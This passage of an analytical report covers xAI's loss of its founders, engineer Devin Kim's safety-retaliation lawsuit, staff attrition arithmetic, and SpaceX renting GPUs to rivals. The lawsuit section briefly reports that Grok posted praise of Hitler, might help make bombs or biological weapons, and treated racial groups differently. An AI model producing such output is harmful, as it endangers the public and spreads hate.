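| Igor Babuschkin | Chief engineer | August 2025 | Started a venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | Came from Microsoft | January 2026 | Health |
| Tony Wu | Led the reasoning team | 9 February 2026 | — |
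| Jimmy Ba | Led research and safety | 10 February 2026 | Tension over model performance |
| Toby Pohlen, Zihang Dai | Researchers | Between 11 February and mid-March 2026 | — |
| Guodong Zhang | Ran image generation | 12 March 2026 | — |
| Manuel Kroiss | Led the first stage of training | March 2026 | — |
| Ross Nordeen | Musk's "right-hand operator" | 27 March 2026 | — |

Until the end of 2025, xAI lost about one founder a year, a common rate in an industry where researchers often move to rivals or start their own companies. It then lost eight in three months, which is unusual even for that industry. Those eight were also hard to replace. Ba, for example, co-wrote the 2014 paper on Adam, a method for adjusting a neural network during training. Other researchers have cited the paper more than 95,000 times.

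No source says any of the eleven was fired, but a resignation under pressure can look voluntary from outside. Ba's departure is the clearest example. He publicly thanked Musk and promised to "continue to stay close as a friend of the team", while The Next Web links his exit to demands for better models, and both accounts may be true.

### Other departures

At least six other researchers left xAI in the few weeks before 11 February, according to Nolan. The company had also lost its general counsel, chief financial officer and head of product engineering over the previous year. Linda Yaccarino left as chief executive of X in July 2025, and by February nobody had replaced her. Dustin Tran, who led post-training, was among those who left later.

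According to Mondaq's *xAI v. OpenAI motion to dismiss granted*, the eight engineers and executives in xAI's failed trade-secrets suit allegedly left for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025, and two of them allegedly took source code and other confidential material. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* reports that Judge Lin left open the possibility of claims by xAI against "a couple of its former employees", though xAI had sued only OpenAI.

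xAI and OpenAI disagree about why a senior finance employee left xAI. In an October 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) wrote that he had refused to take part in or tolerate unlawful activity at xAI, and that he never got the access to financial information that his job required. This is one side's version, since OpenAI was defending itself against xAI and relied partly on the employee's own claim in arbitration.

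In September 2025, the month of the mass layoffs on the team that trains Grok, xAI also fired an engineer named Devin Kim, who later sued.

### Why the founders left

Musk was pressing for better results before most of the founders left. Nolan reports tension inside xAI over the pace of product development, and cites the Financial Times on Musk's frustration with Grok's "companions", chatbot characters that people used less than he had expected. Pressure over results fits the departures of Wu, Ba, Zhang and Kroiss fairly well, since each ran work that determined how good xAI's models were. It does less to explain why Nordeen left, since his job was operations.

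The merger is another possible reason for the departures, since Wu and Ba left about a week after SpaceX bought xAI. They had helped start a small research company, and by the time they left it was a division of a rocket company preparing to go public.

The purchase also let xAI's shareholders take cash at $75.46 a share. A hypothetical founder with a million vested shares could have received about $75 million, which would remove a common reason to stay. The merger and the chance to cash out came on the same day, so the timing of later departures can't be used to separate their effects. Neither explains why four founders left before February.

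Yang's health is the most specific reason anyone has given, and nothing in the public record contradicts it. It applies to him alone.

Musk gave his own explanation for the departures on 12 March, the day Zhang announced that he was leaving. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) quotes him as writing that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was "being rebuilt from the ...". He said Tesla had gone through the same thing.

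Nine of the eleven founders had gone by the end of that day, so Musk may have been describing a plan or making the best of what had already happened. He didn't say whether the people, the software or the way he had organised the company was at fault. The Tesla comparison shows that a company of his can recover from a bad start, but not that losing the founding team helps.

The Next Web draws the opposite conclusion from the same events. It argues that Musk's management produces extraordinary results in hardware but works less well in research, where the best people have many alternatives and little patience for instability. It cites Twitter, which lost roughly 80 percent of its staff within months of his purchase, but that example is weak because Musk laid off a large share of those people himself. The point about alternatives is stronger, since Meta had reportedly offered up to $300 million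 over four years to keep top AI researchers, and rocket engineers have no comparable options.

### The safety engineer's lawsuit

Devin Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and at first reported directly to Musk. His account is in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed in a California court on 9 June. Kim had worked on AI safety at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Before accepting xAI's offer, he asked to speak to Zhang and to Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, about how it handled risk. He says those conversations were important to his decision.

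In December 2024 xAI promoted Kim to lead research tools, and he began reporting to Ba. He says he warned repeatedly that Grok might help people make bombs or biological weapons and that it treated racial groups differently. He moved to the safety team full time in July 2025, after Grok's posts praising Hitler. According to Kim, Ba told him and others that "AI safety is useless", while Musk expected proper safety testing.

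Kim gave Musk an update on his bias project on Friday 12 September. The following Monday, he says, Ba took him to an interview room, told him the project was "not working out" and fired him, shortly before Kim was due to present his work to xAI's leaders. Kim called Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected. That night Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back but got no reply.

Kim is suing for retaliation and wrongful dismissal, and alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting. Under California's whistleblower law, he has to show that his complaints contributed to the firing. xAI would then have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him anyway for legitimate reasons.

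xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), and no later public answer from either company is known. So the detailed account comes from one side. The main witness is not neutral either. Kim had just become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks co-founded. The timing of the firing, three days after the update to Musk, helps Kim's case, but an employer that had already decided to end a project might act in the same week for ordinary reasons.

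Kim's account matters to recruiting, whoever wins. He says he interviewed many candidates, brought in xAI's head of information security through an old professional connection, and recruited a group of former colleagues who built the grok.com website. If so, he was doing much of a talent engineer's job more than a year before the listing appeared, and xAI lost his contacts as well as his engineering skills. He also says that most of the safety team left after he did. A candidate who cares about safety, as Kim did in 2024, would now probably ask harder questions before signing.

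His story also suggests that access to Musk is not always enough to resolve a problem. Kim had reported to Musk and had briefed him the previous Friday, but by his own account he couldn't get an answer when his job depended on it.

### Hires and departures together

A count of recruits means little without a count of the people who leave. Suppose a team has N people at the start of a year, hires H during it, and loses a share q of the people it started with. Next year it has N + H − qN people. The team stops growing or shrinking when hires equal departures, or H = qN, so its size settles at

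N = H/q.

A team that hires 40 people a year levels off at about 133 people if 30 percent leave each year, and at 80 if 50 percent do. With the same work from recruiters, a team of 200 would shrink to 180 after one year and 166 after two at the lower attrition rate, or to 140 and then 110 at the higher rate.

To keep a staff of 133 with half leaving each year, the company would have to hire 67 people a year instead of 40. If one talent engineer can complete ten hires a year, that would take nearly three more talent engineers. Half the team would also be in its first year, so there would be only one experienced colleague to train each newcomer.

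xAI doesn't publish an attrition rate for its engineers. A rate for the whole company wouldn't help much, because the company grew from about thirty people to thousands mainly by adding people who produce training data, and it laid off a third of that team in one month.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, estimated in its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) what share of recruits at rivals of xAI were still at each company after two years. The third column of the table converts this into a yearly rate by assuming that the same share leaves each year, and the last column applies the formula to 40 hires a year.

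| Company | Still there after two years | Implied attrition per year | Size at which a team settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 379 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 342 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 220 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 200 |

If Anthropic and Meta hired the same number of people, Anthropic would end up with a team nearly twice the size of Meta's. The estimates are from 2025, before much of the turnover described here, and public profiles can lag behind job changes.

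xAI's founders would have done well on this measure. Nine of the eleven were still there in July 2025, two years after the company introduced itself, which is 82 percent and slightly better than Anthropic's figure for its recruits. Eight months later the figure was zero. A two-year retention rate can look healthy right up to the point where a whole group leaves together.

### What happens when stars move

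The formula counts a departing founder and a new recruit as one person each. Groysberg and colleagues found that star analysts did worse for years after changing firms, which suggests that a star is often worth less to the new employer than to the old one.

*The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004), their earlier article on the same analysts, also looked at how long the stars stayed. Of those who moved, 36 percent left the new firm within three years and another 29 percent in the next two. A person who has accepted one large offer may well accept the next, which is a risk for Talent Engineering because it identifies people whom every competitor would also like to hire.

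In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), Huckman and Pisano found a similar pattern among heart surgeons who operated at several hospitals during the same period. A surgeon's patients were more likely to survive at a hospital where the surgeon had recently done many operations, but operations elsewhere made no such difference. Some of the skill evidently depended on the colleagues and equipment at that hospital. An engineer hired from Google has years of practice with internal software that xAI doesn't have.

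Departures can also hurt the colleagues who stay. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) compared inventors who had lost a collaborator to early death with similar inventors who had not. Eight years later, the bereaved inventors earned about 4 percent less, and their citation-weighted patent output was about 15 percent lower. Founders who resign can still answer questions from former colleagues, so the loss to xAI may be smaller unless they have joined a rival.

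Some research also supports Musk's view. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that when an eminent life scientist died, outsiders published about 8 percent more in that scientist's field, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Leaders can unintentionally keep out newcomers and their ideas, so the departure of eleven founders could have opened up xAI in the same way. But the outsiders in that study had years to develop their work in an already healthy field, while xAI was trying to rebuild its models as competitors released new ones every few months.

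### "Fallen behind"

Musk had said in March that xAI trailed its competitors in coding. The Next Web reports that he went further on 13 March, acknowledging that its coding tools could not compete with Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The admission is easier to believe because it went against his interests. Tesla had invested $2 billion in xAI in January, and Tesla shareholders were suing Musk over the investment.

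Musk had promised that xAI would overtake the others by the middle of the year. In mid-August, on the day SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, he told Cursor's staff in a video meeting that the AI business had fallen behind, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Pearl adds that the report relies on five anonymous insiders. Musk called Tesla and SpaceX dominant, in contrast to the AI business, and praised Anthropic. He also said that AI would become too advanced for people to control, and gave this as a reason for SpaceX to build it first.

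That same month he briefly renamed an internal chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". The name became public in a New York Times report on 23 November. *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026) summarises the report. SpaceX did not comment. According to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), the chat included hundreds of engineers, and Musk posted data there comparing the company unfavourably with its rivals.

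The March admission, the $60 billion purchase of Cursor and xAI's own programmers choosing Claude make it hard to read the chat name as only an attempt to motivate staff. The name alone would be poor evidence, because a chief executive may exaggerate bad news to make people work harder. Benchmark scores would add precision, but Musk told his staff that "the only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU, not benchmarks." GPUs are the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

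### Renting computers to competitors

By that measure, the AI business did best by renting its chips to competitors. In May, SpaceX made a deal with Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, which grew during the year. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which was due in December 2026, according to 凤凰网's account of Anthropic's share prospectus.

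Google's contract covers about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from October 2026 to June 2029, at $920 million a month according to SpaceX's filings. The New York Times put Google's payments at about $800 million, but the figure in the filings is probably the better one for the full contract.

Ehsan reports that the AI business had revenue of $7.6 billion in the third quarter, out of $14.6 billion for SpaceX as a whole. Its first-quarter revenue was $818 million. Improvements to Grok can't explain a ninefold increase in six months, so most of it must have come from rent, with Cursor's sales adding something from August.

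IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) stresses that the rent's headline value of $120.5 billion through 2029 is a ceiling. The no-cancellation periods end in January and March 2027. After that, either side can cancel with 90 days' written notice, so Anthropic could be out of the agreements by mid-2027.

These contracts put a price on the computing power that xAI offers recruits. Google's works out to about $8,400 per GPU per month. At that rate, xAI could rent out the 1,000 GPUs a researcher uses in a two-week experiment for nearly $4 million, if another customer wanted them. The top published salary of $600,000 would rent six GPUs for a year. An engineer who uses a few hundred chips badly therefore costs xAI far more than a salary, which is a good reason to hire selectively.

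It also gives Musk a reason to watch how staff use the chips. According to 凤凰网, he has told some engineers to justify their GPU use every week in the group chat and warned that anyone who wasted GPUs while the company was behind could lose their job. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) also treats the warning as a threat of dismissal. A rule like this discourages waste, but it also discourages experiments that might fail, which are much of a researcher's work. Someone who joined xAI for its computers could reasonably feel that the job was no longer what they had been offered.

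SpaceX narrowed its own AI work in the same months. It disbanded the team behind its image generator, Grok Imagine, and moved staff from Digital Optimus, a project to build an AI office worker, to work on Grok's core abilities (Kitson, 2026, *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*). Kitson also writes that the company ended an "AI tutoring programme" in September, but Ehsan says it closed the AI companions project that month. Ehsan's account is more likely, since Musk was already unhappy with the companions in February, so the cut probably did not involve xAI's AI tutors.

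SpaceX still wants computing power for itself. In November it announced plans to spend $74 billion on data centres in Arizona and Texas, which could serve Grok, paying customers or both.

### Whether the results measure the unit

None of these results is a fair test of Talent Engineering, because a new engineer takes months to affect a model. Someone whom a talent engineer first wrote to in January 2026 might accept in March, start in May after collecting a bonus from the old employer, and spend the summer learning xAI's software. Their work might first appear in a model released that winter. On this timetable, the unit's recruits could hardly have touched the models Musk was talking about in his March admission, and even his August admission came too early to reflect much of their work.

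The unit's effect is also hard to isolate because so much else changed in the same months. SpaceX bought xAI in February, the last founders left in March, managers reorganised the engineers in April, the rentals began in May and Cursor arrived in August. Even if the unit had recruited Milich and Ginsberg, and Grok's coding then improved sharply, nobody could say how much of the credit belonged to them and how much to the rest of Cursor, which joined five months later.

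The departures don't show how well the unit worked either. All eleven founders had joined before the unit is known to have existed, and a recruiter can do little about a quarrel between a founder and the chief executive. xAI might have fallen further behind without its talent engineers, or they might have made no difference.

Retention among the unit's own recruits would be a more direct measure, if xAI published it, but small numbers would make it hard to interpret. Suppose half of xAI's engineers leave within a year, but only six of the unit's 20 hires do, or 30 percent. A unit no better than xAI's other recruiters would do that well or better about 6 percent of the time. If the unit hired fewer people, the gap would have to be even larger to rule out luck.

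The comparison would also be slightly unfair to the unit. The people it looks for get the most offers from other companies, so they may leave sooner than ordinary recruits even when the talent engineer chose well. xAI could allow for this by comparing them with engineers of similar standing hired by other routes. Because the unit is small, xAI might need several years of hiring to get a clear answer.
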